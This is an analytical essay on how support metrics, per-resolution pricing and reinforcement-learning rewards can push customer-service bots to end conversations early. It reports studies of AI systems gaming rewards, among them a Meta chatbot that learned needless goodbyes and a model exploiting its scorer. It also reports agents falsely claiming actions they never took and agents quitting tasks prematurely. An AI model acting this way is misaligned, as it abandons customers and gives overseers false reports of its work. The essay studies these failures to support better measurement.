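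These results are compatible with the multitask model because the assistant changed what agents could do, not just what the firm paid them for. Agents could already hurry through chats without the assistant, but it gave them better suggestions and links to technical documents, which can both save time and improve the answer. When the software broke down, agents who had used it still performed better than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned something.

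Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by an index of speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. The lowest fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant. The top fifth, who had less to learn, had no gain on that measure, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell by small but statistically significant amounts. One explanation the researchers offer is that the suggestions led these agents to choose a quick, easy reply instead of working out their own as they had before. Top agents also followed the suggestions more often over time.

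Ni and colleagues found a similar split in the Alibaba experiment. The average rate of repeat contacts did not change, but for the 20% of agents with the best customer ratings before the experiment, access to the assistant increased repeat contacts within three days by 0.9 percentage points and lowered ratings by 0.28 points out of five. These agents' chats did not become significantly shorter, so the decline in quality would not have been visible in handle time.

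The likely reason is that these agents were dividing their attention. Alibaba's agents handled between two and three chats at once on average. When top agents used the assistant, they seem to have spent more time in other customers' chats, and they replied more slowly in the later stages of the original one. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, which is consistent with customers returning to an unfinished conversation. Ni and colleagues treat this explanation as suggestive because they did not assign agents' attention at random. It still shows how a firm could handle more chats per hour but serve customers worse, without shortening any chat.

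A simpler explanation for the average result at Alibaba is that the company's rules on what agents could offer did not change, so an agent who understood a refund problem sooner could still give only the refund the rules allowed. Speed and resolution can rise together when a lack of knowledge holds agents back, but when they lack authority, faster diagnosis mainly makes the conversation more pleasant.

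None of these studies directly tested the effect of a handle-time target by varying it and counting transfers and repeat calls. Together they support the narrower conclusion that handle time can fall because of skill, neglect or hanging up, and that handle time alone cannot show which.

### From people to bots

A bot does not get tired, so it lacks the motive of the agents in the Israeli case, who hung up to rest. It closes early only if its training or instructions favour closing, for example when the expected gain from another turn is smaller than the penalty for taking it. The weakness in measurement that let the Israeli case continue for ten months can still occur with bots.

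The multitask model applies partly to bots. One of its reasons for weaker incentives, that workers dislike uncertain pay, doesn't apply to them. But speed and care still compete, because each question or record check adds a turn, and a reward that penalizes turns is lower when the bot takes more care.

Weak incentives also affect bots differently from people. A flat wage works for people who would do a decent job anyway, but a bot that learns only from its reward would learn nothing useful from a flat one. A language model has learned a good deal about helping customers before anyone rewards it for speed, so a small reward for speed may leave most of that behaviour in place. The work can also be divided. In products such as Fin, the model that writes replies does not decide when a conversation is over, but it can still drive customers away with unhelpful replies.

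The hang-ups at the Israeli bank were also limited to some agents, so a customer who was cut off could call back and would probably reach someone else. Copies of a bot usually share one policy, so a customer who tries again with the same problem may well be cut off again. But a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once.

Conversations ended early may be harder to detect with bots than they were at the bank. A human agent can hardly solve a banking problem in under ten seconds, so a cluster of calls that short was suspicious in itself. But a bot can answer a simple question correctly in one message, so its good conversations may be as short as its abandoned ones.

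## Counting a silent customer as a solved problem

A chat can leave the same record whether the problem was solved or abandoned. In the double-charge example, the customer wrote nothing after the bot sent her a help link, but she might also have written nothing if the link had helped. The shop's rule for handling silence determines whether her chat counts as a success.

### Six endings and their scores

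The table shows how the usual measures treat six ways in which a conversation can end. For containment it uses Decagon's broad definition.

| How the conversation ends | Containment | Resolution rate | Resolution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms the fix | Contained | Solved | Stops at the confirmation |
| The customer falls silent after an answer | Contained | Solved, if the firm assumes so | Stops when the waiting period runs out |
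| The customer leaves in anger without writing anything | Contained | Same as silence | Same as silence |
| The line drops | Contained | Usually the same as silence if the bot had already answered | Stops at the timeout |
| The bot hands off to a person | Not contained | Not solved by the bot | Runs until the person closes the case |
| The bot tells the customer to write again later | Contained | Solved, if the firm treats that message as an answer | Stops, then starts from zero with the new case |

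Containment treats every one of these endings except the handoff as a success.

Resolution rate is stricter, but how much stricter depends on the firm. Most definitions exclude a conversation if the customer types a complaint before leaving, because the software can detect it, so the errors come mainly from customers who leave silently. Resolution time has a different weakness. If a bot tells a customer to write again tomorrow, one long case becomes two short ones, and the average falls even though the customer waits longer.

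### What vendors count as a resolution

These rules matter more when a price depends on them. Several vendors charge the companies that run their bots for each resolution. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its bot, Fin. *Agentforce Pricing* lists Salesforce's Help Agent at $2 per resolution. Zendesk gives each account an allowance of resolutions and, since May 2026, has deducted only those that pass a review.

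| | Intercom | Zendesk, new rules | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 24 hours, by a staff member's account in 2025 | 72 hours | 2 hours in messaging, 10 minutes by phone |
| Silence after an answer | Resolved | Resolved, in one of two grades | Resolved, after at least two turns |
| Automated review afterwards | None | A language model reads the conversation | None |
| What the client pays for silence | $0.99 | Nothing, unless the conversation passes the review | $2 |
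| If the customer returns | Intercom withdraws the charge, but only for a return to the same conversation | A message within 72 hours delays the decision | The rules look only at the session itself |

Intercom's definition doesn't specify how long the waiting period is. The 24-hour figure comes from an Intercom support engineer's April 2025 reply to *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a complaint by the forum user bosbeest (2025).

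Intercom openly says that when a customer leaves frustrated with Fin's answer, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution and the client pays. The client pays nothing if Fin detects the frustration and escalates, or if Fin's last message was an unanswered clarifying question. If a customer asks for a person and the client has set Fin to collect some details first, the conversation still counts as resolved when the customer then goes quiet. This rule is harder to defend, and Intercom doesn't explain how it fits with a promise on the same page not to bill for any conversation in which the customer explicitly asks for a human.

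In an interview quoted in Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Salesforce senior vice-president Prasad Raje explained how the company counts resolutions. A session is a resolution if it has at least two turns, the customer's last feedback is not explicitly negative, and the customer did not escalate to a human. An escalated session can still count if the customer gives explicitly positive feedback. Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, and Raje answered that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next." When Salesforce announced the product, it promised that a customer who "walks away unhappy" would cost the client nothing. Under Raje's rules, the client avoids the charge only if the customer says she is unhappy before leaving.

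Zendesk sorts conversations into three tiers. If the bot passes the customer to a person, the conversation is an assisted escalation. If the customer asks for nothing more within 72 hours, a language model assesses whether the bot satisfied the request. The conversation counts as a verified resolution if it passes this check and a contained one if it fails. Only verified resolutions use up the client's allowance. Atlassian, another software company, has a similar rule that requires a complete answer and a favourable verdict from a language model, according to *About customer service agent resolutions*.

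Some of Zendesk's clients are still on an older scheme, because the company usually moves them to the new one when they renew. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes the older rules, which already included a language-model check for chat but not for automatic email replies that suggest help articles. Those email cases counted as resolved if the customer clicked on an article and nobody replied publicly for the next 72 hours.

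One client described what this did in a busy season. A customer wrote at 6:30 on a Thursday morning and found the suggested articles unhelpful. The client's staff answered at about ten on Monday. By then more than 72 hours had passed and the software had already recorded the problem as solved by the bot, so slower replies from staff would raise the bot's recorded success rate.

Sierra, which builds support bots for large brands, writes in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that it agrees on the criteria for each outcome with the client in advance, and that in most cases it doesn't charge for an unresolved or escalated conversation. Whether a customer's silence counts as a resolution therefore depends on the contract.

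### What the rules favour

Sierra argues that this kind of pricing aligns its interests with its clients'. That is largely right compared with charging per user or per conversation, where the vendor earns the same whether or not the bot helps anyone. But the alignment depends on what counts as a solved problem. If the vendor also charges when a customer stops replying, it earns as much from a customer who gave up as from one who got her refund.

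The bot doesn't receive the money, so a price affects its behaviour only if the vendor trains it on billable resolutions or uses them to choose between versions. The discussion below therefore covers the behaviour each rule would favour, which may not be what any vendor's bot has learned.

Under Intercom's rule, the vendor can earn more when the bot guesses at an answer than when it asks a clarifying question. Suppose one customer in five leaves after the bot's next message, whatever it is. If the message is an answer, the vendor collects $0.99 for each of those customers. If it is a clarifying question, the vendor collects nothing for them, so asking first costs it about 20 cents per conversation unless better answers later make up the difference. Not charging for unanswered questions is sensible, but it has this unfortunate side effect.

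Salesforce's rule, as Raje states it, has no such exception. It protects clients from paying for someone who leaves after a single exchange, but a bot could meet the two-turn minimum by asking an unnecessary question and getting any reply. The waiting period is also so short that a customer who tests a suggested repair and comes back three hours later has already been counted as a resolution.

Zendesk's review makes sending a stock help link less profitable, because a link that plainly doesn't fit the question should fail. But the reviewing model checks only the text of the conversation. A commenter in a thread started by evidueMaker (2026), *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, points out that a customer can leave happy after Fin promises a refund, whether or not the refund went through. The same would be true of any bot reviewed only on its conversations,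 so this rule favours bots that sound as if they have solved the problem. Zendesk also runs the reviewer that its revenue depends on, and a lenient reviewer would earn it more, at least until clients began checking.

Intercom used to earn nothing when Fin handed a conversation over to a person. In *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), the company announced that it would also charge the same $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the client has designed to end with a handoff, such as gathering the details of a disputed payment. Intercom therefore no longer loses money when Fin hands over such a case. It still earns nothing from a handoff that the customer requests, so in those conversations it remains better off if the customer leaves silently.

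Clients can also have a financial reason to delay helping their customers. bosbeest works for a company that supplies photography equipment to theme parks and museums, where a breakdown quickly produces a queue of annoyed visitors. When Fin gave a customer a wrong answer and staff stepped in before the customer had asked for a person, Intercom counted an assumed resolution and charged for it. It was cheaper to let the customer work through all the wrong steps and wait for a complaint. During a server outage, the company paid about a dollar for each customer that staff quickly reassured.

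Intercom had the rule because a dishonest client could otherwise avoid paying by interrupting after every correct answer, before the customer had time to confirm it. In May 2025 Intercom announced at a product event that a reply from staff would cancel the charge. It then withdrew the statement as a mistake, according to *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (2025), a second thread by the same user. The current rules still charge when staff step in before the customer has asked for more help.

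### Why vendors count silence at all

Many satisfied customers leave without clicking the "yes" button to confirm that they got the information they needed. A Zendesk employee makes this point in *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024), a feedback thread that the company's Shawna James opened. A vendor paid only for confirmations would earn nothing for a lot of useful work.

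Suppose that out of 100 customers, 15 confirm that the bot helped, 15 ask for a person and 70 fall silent. Counting only confirmations gives a resolution rate of 15%, while counting silence as well gives 85%. The true rate could be anywhere between the two. If the bot had solved the problem for 60% of the silent customers, the true rate would be 57%, which is closer to 85% than to 15%.

But the two errors affect a bot differently. As long as satisfied customers confirm at a fairly steady rate, a count of confirmations is too low but still rises when the bot solves more problems. A count that includes silence rises whenever people leave, for any reason. Fin's resolution rate rose this way when Intercom delayed the bot's replies.

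Confirmations are not perfect either. Intercom accepts "Ok thanks" as one, and a customer may write that out of politeness before trying the fix.

Clients have posted some figures on how many silent customers still have a problem, and the figures vary widely. In bosbeest's second thread, Fin took part in 40 conversations over four weeks and counted 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged that nine of those were not solved. By that judgment, the resolution rate was 17.5% instead of 40% (bosbeest gives 12.5%, which doesn't match these counts). In Zendesk's thread, the client with the busy season tested article suggestions on about 100 tickets and found that roughly 30% were not solved.

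In earlier posts in the same thread, from May and June 2024, one client said silent exits made up about 60% of the resolutions Zendesk had counted. Another faced a bill for 2,100 resolutions, of which customers had confirmed 401. Zendesk replied that it was correcting cases in which the bot had not understood the question, and its rules have since changed. But a client with about 2,000 Fin conversations a month audited them and typically found only a handful of wrong resolutions. In most of those, the client said, the customer had not followed good instructions or had disliked a correct answer.

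People post in such threads mostly because something has annoyed them, so these numbers can't give a typical rate. They do suggest that the rate varies widely between companies. Intercom's average resolution rate of 67%, announced in March 2026, includes assumed resolutions, so it has the same ambiguity.

Kapture's *Reward Hacking* describes a client of an unnamed platform whose dashboard showed confirmed resolutions at 6 to 7% of volume and assumed ones at close to 60%. Kapture sells a competing product and names neither the client nor the forum where the numbers appeared. Without the original post, the figures are only an anecdote. One of Intercom's clients reports a confirmed rate of nearly 30%, up from 15% before it let Fin learn from past conversations, so a share as low as 6% is not universal.

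### Customers who return and customers who give up

Treating a customer's silence as success also hides the problems that a rushed bot leaves unsolved. If one bot spends ten minutes on a contact and solves 90% of problems, and another spends four minutes and solves 30%, the faster bot looks 60% better by handle time.

Now suppose that every customer with an unsolved problem comes back, and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. If that chance is q, a customer needs on average

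1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … = 1/q

contacts. The careful bot needs 1.1 contacts per solved problem and the hasty one 3.3. Multiplying by the minutes per contact gives 11.1 minutes for the careful bot and 13.3 for the hasty one, which is therefore slower at the actual job. The result depends on the numbers. If the hasty bot solved more than 36% of problems per contact, it would use less time overall, though its customers would still have to come back again and again. The assumption of equal chances is also generous to it, because a bot that has failed on a problem once will probably fail on it again.

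Some customers give up. If a share r of the customers with unsolved problems returns after each failed contact, the average number of contacts per customer falls to

1 / (1 − r(1 − q))

The last column below is the resolution rate that a firm would report if it treated every contact without a return as solved.

| Unsolved customers who return | Bot | Customers helped in the end | Minutes per customer | Minutes per solved problem | Reported resolution rate |
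|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Careful | 100% | 11.1 | 11.1 | 90% |
| All | Hasty | 100% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 30% |
| Half | Careful | 95% | 10.5 | 11.1 | 95% |
| Half | Hasty | 46% | 6.2 | 13.3 | 65% |
| None | Careful | 90% | 10 | 11.1 | 100% |
| None | Hasty | 30% | 4 | 13.3 | 100% |

As more customers give up, the hasty bot helps fewer of them, but every measure the firm can easily see improves. The bot's minutes per customer fall from 13.3 to 4, and its reported resolution rate rises from 30% to 100%. Once more than about 9% of customers with unsolved problems give up after each failed contact, the hasty bot takes less of the firm's time per customer than the careful one.

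Minutes per solved problem stay at 11.1 and 13.3 throughout, because giving up reduces minutes and solutions in the same proportion. A firm would want this figure, but to calculate it, the firm has to know which problems the bot solved. If it assumes that every customer who left was satisfied, it gets minutes per customer instead and ranks the bots in the wrong order.

Per-resolution pricing can add to the problem. Suppose half of the unsolved customers return, nobody asks for a person, and the vendor charges $0.99 for every conversation that ends in thanks or silence. If returning customers open new conversations, 1,000 customers produce 1,538 charges with the hasty bot and 1,053 with the careful one. The vendor earns more from the hasty bot, and the client pays $3.30 for each problem actually solved, compared with $1.10 with the careful bot. Intercom's deduction removes that extra income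 when customers return to the same conversation. Each customer then produces one charge with either bot, although the client still pays about $2.15 per solved problem with the hasty one.

evidueMaker, who discloses an interest in building a product to find such cases, notes that the deduction doesn't apply when a customer emails or phones instead. Zendesk's older rules also count one person's contacts through different channels as separate interactions. If the customer with the double charge phones the shop the next day, the bot is still credited with a resolution, and the time a human agent spends on her refund counts toward the call centre's handle time.

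## How early ending enters language-model agents

A vendor that counts silence as success may also use that measure to train its bot. Training a language-model agent requires a simulated customer, a way of ending the conversation, a grader and an update to the model, and each of these can bias the agent towards ending early.

### One training run

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) describe such a run in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They trained two open Qwen models on airline tasks from τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. Each task includes a customer's details, a request, and the database contents that a correct solution should produce.

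The run starts when a simulated customer, played by a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, from written instructions, states a problem. Simulated customers are usually easier to serve than real ones because they hold the full task and can supply any detail the agent asks for. They may also be easier to please. If the simulated customer accepts any polite answer, a bot can finish the double-charge case by promising that the billing team will look into it. It is unclear whether training with harder customers would help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents that received only part of the simulated customer's reply during training. These agents served such customers no better than agents trained on complete replies.

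The agent then talks to the customer and calls tools, which are functions that look up or change records. Any penalty on turns, or on tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), applies during this stage. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to ask users better questions, starts from such a reward, with a score for how much of the needed answer the model has covered, minus a fixed amount λ for each turn. By the continue-or-close rule, one more question is worth asking only if it raises the coverage score by more than λ.

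Modecrua and colleagues used no turn penalty, but one of their rewards still discouraged lookups. It gave 1 point for each correct action and 0.3 for each lookup. In failed conversations, the penalty for failing outweighed the small credit for lookups, so training made lookups less likely. The larger model solved 54% of test tasks when trained with this reward, compared with 68% when rewarded only for the final result. However, they attribute about 70% of that gap to a lower learning rate, and they don't report the model ending any conversations early.

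In tests of this type, the simulated customer usually ends the episode. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for safety tests, gives typical instructions, which tell the customer to send one marker when it has met its goal and another when the agent transfers it. The conversation stops after 100 turns at most. A bot in this arrangement can't hang up, as it could if it had an unrestricted closing action.

Some designs end an episode on weaker signs. The simulation in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) stops when the customer accepts a solution explicitly or implicitly, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) lets an episode end when the customer stops sending messages. Ending on implicit acceptance is the training counterpart of an assumed resolution. It does harm only if the reward counts implicit acceptance as success. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*'s example, the agent earns a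 reward only when a separate signal indicates an outcome such as a resolved issue.

The airline run also had a cap of 40 turns. A problem that needs 45 turns can never earn a reward under that cap, so the bot gets no practice in finishing it. The cap is harmless if nearly all problems fit under it. Tightening the cap after training can also hurt performance. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents' advantage over untrained ones may shrink or even reverse when they are allowed fewer interactions. This is probably because training mainly improves performance on long tasks and recovery from errors, and a short conversation leaves no room for either.

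Researchers had concerns about simulated customers before language models began playing them. In *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, Liu and Lane (2017) trained an agent and a simulated customer together on restaurant searches. Each dialogue ended when the customer ended it or after 20 turns. The success rate rose from 35.3% before this training to as much as 64.7%. During testing, Liu and Lane kept some randomness in the customer's choices, partly to keep the two programs from exploiting the game by cooperating too well.

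The grader then scores the episode. Modecrua and colleagues used a final-state check, which gives 1 if the database matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't, so promising a refund without issuing it scores 0. *MUA-RL* (2025) also rewards only full completion, to stop agents from collecting points for well-formed tool calls. But when the agent should refuse a request, the correct database is the unchanged one, so an agent that immediately hands the customer off can pass if only the database is checked.

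A grader that reads only the transcript, as in Zendesk's review, can't distinguish a refund from a promise of one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second model scored each reply, and the conversation's reward was the average score. The trained model learned to exploit the scorer, for example by stacking several questions in one reply, whether the training covered single replies or whole conversations. Although that exploit added questions, averaging could discourage them in a bot that can close a chat. If a warm first reply scores 8 and the necessary request for an order number scores 5, asking lowers the average from 8 to 6.5.

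Finally, the training algorithm updates the policy. The airline run used variants of GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same task (four in this case). In its basic form, each attempt gets the value

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where R is the attempt's own reward. The update makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If the reward is only ever 1 or 0, four failures all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

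A turn penalty changes this. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per turn and the bot fails four times at a hard billing case, after 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns. The rewards are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8, which the formula turns into about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, so the update favours the quickest failure. A penalty of 0.005 per turn would give the same four values, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If the 16-turn attempt had succeeded and earned a bonus of 1, it would have received +1.5 and the quickest failure only +0.2. A penalty that is tiny compared with the bonus can therefore still have its full effect on problems the bot has not yet learned to solve.

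Trainers often also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. Lambert notes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation, though training may then take more steps. The penalty would slow a drift towards quick failures without changing which attempts earn the most reward.

In the airline run, the trained agents got better. The larger model's success rate on new tasks rose from 58.0% to 69.5% with the final version of the reward. In one example, a customer flattered the agent while asking it to cancel two bookings and change a third. The untrained model failed after 56 turns and 27 minutes, while the trained one succeeded in 28 turns and under ten minutes. As with human agents, shorter conversations alone aren't evidence that the agent is ending them early.

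A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 on reinforcement learning for service agents found no report of an agent that had learned to close or hand off conversations too soon, and no deployed language-model support bot shown to have learned this in training. Runs like the one above are unlikely to produce this behavior because they reward a correct final result and let the customer end the conversation. They provide little evidence about how a bot would behave if its reward counted silent customers as successes.

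### The forms it can take

Early ending need not look like a hang-up. The double-charge case could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Form | What the bot does | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Early goodbye | Wishes the customer a nice day before checking anything | A turn cost and an unrestricted closing action |
| Generic link | Sends the help page about billing | A count that treats silence as success |
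| Answer before a needed question | Says that duplicate charges usually disappear, without asking for the order number | A turn cost, or a grader that prefers confident answers |
| Unnecessary handoff | Passes her to a person although it could make the refund | A handoff that counts as success |
| False claim of action | Says that it has refunded her without calling the refund tool | A customer or grader that sees only the conversation |

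The most direct evidence from training is for answering too soon. In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then tested the models in conversations where the user begins with an incomplete problem and adds the missing facts over several turns. After training, the models were more likely to answer directly and less likely to ask questions. Final accuracy was higher in conversations where the first attempt at an answer came later. The reward had no term for speed, but it also gave no credit for asking a question.

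This training still helped overall, since it made the models better at maths. Wang and colleagues got a further gain by removing facts from some training problems and rewarding the model for not answering those.

| Accuracy in conversations | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | With incomplete problems added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) | 17.0% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
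| Larger model (7 billion parameters) | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |

The paper claims an average improvement of about 75% over ordinary training, but its results show that gain only over the untrained models. The gains over ordinary training are about 26% and 17%. The remedy also gives a refusal the same reward as a clarifying question when a problem is incomplete, so a customer-service bot trained this way might learn to say that it can't help.

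False claims of action also appear in current models. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench and had a language model compare what each agent told the customer with the tools it had called. Claims matched actions in 93% of GPT-5's airline conversations and 79% of Mistral-Large-3's. For retail tasks, the rates were 99% and 93%. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would make a change, got their approval, and then never called the tool.

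Some of these cases were not the agent's fault, because the simulated customer occasionally approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act. Cao and colleagues tested the models as released, so their results show that agents make false claims of this kind, but not that any reward taught them to.

### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

The same search found only one developer's report of a language model learning to end conversations needlessly. It comes from Meta, and speed was not a factor. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes work on the Meta AI chatbot, a general assistant rather than a support bot. Users can react to a reply with a heart. The team trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as part of the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

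People give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often as a friendly end to a chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Han and colleagues compared three versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
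|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both trained versions ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question as the baseline did. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. In one sample conversation, a user greeted the assistant, and the reply that scored higher for hearts said how nice it had been to chat. Average reply length hardly changed, so measuring length would not have revealed these changes.

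Some of the extra goodbyes were surely appropriate, but the numbers don't show how many, because Han and colleagues identified the needless ones by reading examples without counting them. A question such as "How can I help you further?" is also no great loss. But the same thing could easily happen with support bots. Customers also tend to say thanks at the end of a conversation, so a bot trained to earn thanks might learn to end conversations in ways that invite it.

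Lambert suggests that developers may come to train chatbots on users' actions, such as closing the tab, that indicate how good the last reply was. A trainer who used a support vendor's count of resolutions would often have to treat closing the tab as a success.

### Penalties on length

The most common reward for speed in current language-model training applies to reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes time and money, so trainers penalise length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual form, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct answer of L tokens earns

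1 − γL

where γ here is a small penalty per token. Giving up earns nothing under this reward, which is an advantage over a penalty on every answer. It can still favour a hasty answer. Suppose a short answer loses 5% of its reward to the penalty and is right 60% of the time, while a longer one loses 30% and is right 75% of the time. The short answer earns 0.57 on average and the longer one 0.525.

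*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding such a penalty to a reward for correctness often lowers performance. One of the two causes it gives is that the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. A hard problem needs more steps, so its solution loses more of the reward.

Another design compares each correct answer with other correct answers to the same problem. As set out in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a correct answer earns

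1 − α·σ((L − mean) / standard deviation)

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At the strongest setting tested there, α = 1, an answer of average length earns 0.5. One that is two standard deviations shorter earns 0.88, and one that is two standard deviations longer earns 0.12. Hard problems no longer lose out merely for being hard, but an unusually careful solution still earns far less than a brisk one.

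Limits on length can be harsher than penalties. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the maximum length. Consider a model that is close to the limit without a solution. If it carries on, it will either find the right answer, with probability p, or overrun, so it earns 2p − 1 on average. A wrong answer earns 0, so carrying on pays only if p is above 50%. If a guess would be right one time in five, p has to be above 60%. (This leaves out the paper's separate bonus for short correct answers.)

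The loss of accuracy can be avoided. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes it to poor optimisation and uses the simplest length penalty, cutting off long answers. With several corrections to the training method, it shortened outputs by over 70% and exceeded the accuracy of all earlier baselines. A length penalty also worked surprisingly well in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) on a task with only two possible answers, although the paper suggests it may be hard to balance for long pieces of writing.

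Models can also stop reasoning when there is no penalty on length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model rewarded only for right answers gradually shortened its responses to almost nothing. The paper's full method, which also graded the reasoning and regulated length, kept responses stable. Without its length penalty, that method produced responses that grew without limit. Terse answers therefore don't necessarily result from a reward for speed.

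These results concern the length of single answers, not support conversations. A support agent may use its reasoning to check whether two payments belong to one order, so it would be worth measuring whether a length penalty removes that check.

### Work declared finished too soon

Task agents can stop early even when there is no customer to send away. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions hold, and distinguishes it from the opposite fault, in which an agent keeps working after its final answer. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3.7-max, given a whole research project to carry out, stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had produced a hypothesis but run no experiment, and it announced that it was ready for its next instruction. It scored zero, so the test itself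 did not reward stopping early.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) measured how often coding agents declare work finished too soon. It asked them to build 104 complete software projects and recorded whether and when they called the tool that marks a project as finished.

| Model | Declared finished in under 100 turns | Never declared finished |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% |
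| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% |

These models are from 2025, and they differ far too much to support a general rule about language models. The 100-turn cutoff is also rough, since it would count a project completed quickly as an early stop. GPT-5 mainly had the opposite problem of never finishing.

Premature stopping is associated with poor results. In *BixBench3* (2026), a test on computational biology, a language model labelled the faults in each attempt. Premature termination was about twice as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as among all attempts, and only one of the 65 best attempts had it. But an agent may stop because it is already stuck, in which case stopping is a result of the failure rather than its cause.

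Labels for early endings often cover both agents that chose to quit and agents that were cut off. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) counted 24 early stops for one agent and 28 for another, but its category includes runs that hit a 30-step limit. *UniACE* (2026) separates the two more carefully, using explicit signals from the software to distinguish timeouts, step limits and overflowing context (more text than the model can take in) from bad decisions.

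A better test is to make the agent continue and see whether it succeeds. *Reveree* (2026) did this with agents that reverse-engineer software, or work out what a program does without its source code. Of 852 failed runs, 50% ran out of budget, 25% gave up and 19% reached a cap on planning rounds. OpenAI's Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, but when the researchers made it persist, it solved only 10 to 15% of the tasks it had abandoned. Under one strategy, Claude Opus solved a similar share of the tasks it had failed, 14%, when the researchers raised its budget from $3 to $5 per task.

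Most of Codex's exits were not early endings in the sense used here, because more of the same work would not have solved the problem. The failed agents had usually identified the broad structure of the program but not the details. The remaining 10 to 15% is a reasonable estimate of early ending in that setting, but the figure would probably differ for billing disputes.

When coding agents cannot complete a task, they more often continue too long than stop too early. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs and then blocked the repairs, for instance by making the files read-only. When only outside help could remove the block, the agents had enough evidence of this after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs used all 80 steps allowed. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards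 completed tasks. If they are right, the usual reward for coding agents discourages early ending, and a reward for speed would have to outweigh that effect.

### The same behaviour without training

A few lines of instructions can change when an agent stops. *Knowing When to Stop* also tested the same models, without retraining them, after adding a tool for handing the task to a person and instructions to use it for persistent faults. Where outside help was necessary, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

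The change also produced some unnecessary handoffs. In ten runs, the fault was temporary and would have cleared after two failed calls, but the agent handed off without a repair. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a drop that was not statistically significant at the paper's strict threshold. The trade was clearly worthwhile overall, but it might not be for a support operator whose cases are mostly solvable.

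Models also respond very differently to the same instructions. With the handoff tool, Kimi K2.5 went from usually exhausting its budget to rarely doing so, while Qwen3-Coder-30B requested help in only 19.7% of the runs that required it. An operator who strengthens the wording to get more handoffs from one model may get far too many after switching to a more responsive one.

Software can now search for instructions too. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026), a language model writes notes for a customer-service agent's instructions, and a loop selects among them using scores on development tasks, without changing the agent's own model. In one variant, the model writing the notes is given feedback on scores but no conversations. The paper uses a benchmark's measure of success. If the score instead rewarded shorter handle time, the same process could produce an instruction to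 close conversations early.

Small changes can add up in ordinary version tests as well. Suppose a bot ends 5% of its conversations early. In each round, a team tries five new prompts that happen to change this share by −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 percentage points, and it keeps the fastest. If the prompts differ in speed only because of early endings, the share rises by two points a round and reaches 25% after ten rounds. Nobody has to write an instruction to hurry, and each step is small enough to escape notice.

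Companies can also use a model's score to decide which version customers get. Han and colleagues found that their predicted-heart score, averaged over 10,000 prompts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests of ten earlier versions, none of which had trained directly on hearts. Han and colleagues propose using the score to block releases that users would like less, but only together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Used alone, the score would tend to favour versions that say goodbye more often.

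A developer can look for the cause of early endings by running the same model on the same cases with a neutral prompt. If the early endings disappear, the original prompt caused them, and restoring an older version of the prompt fixes them the same day. If they persist under several different prompts, the cause is more likely the model's training or the software around it.

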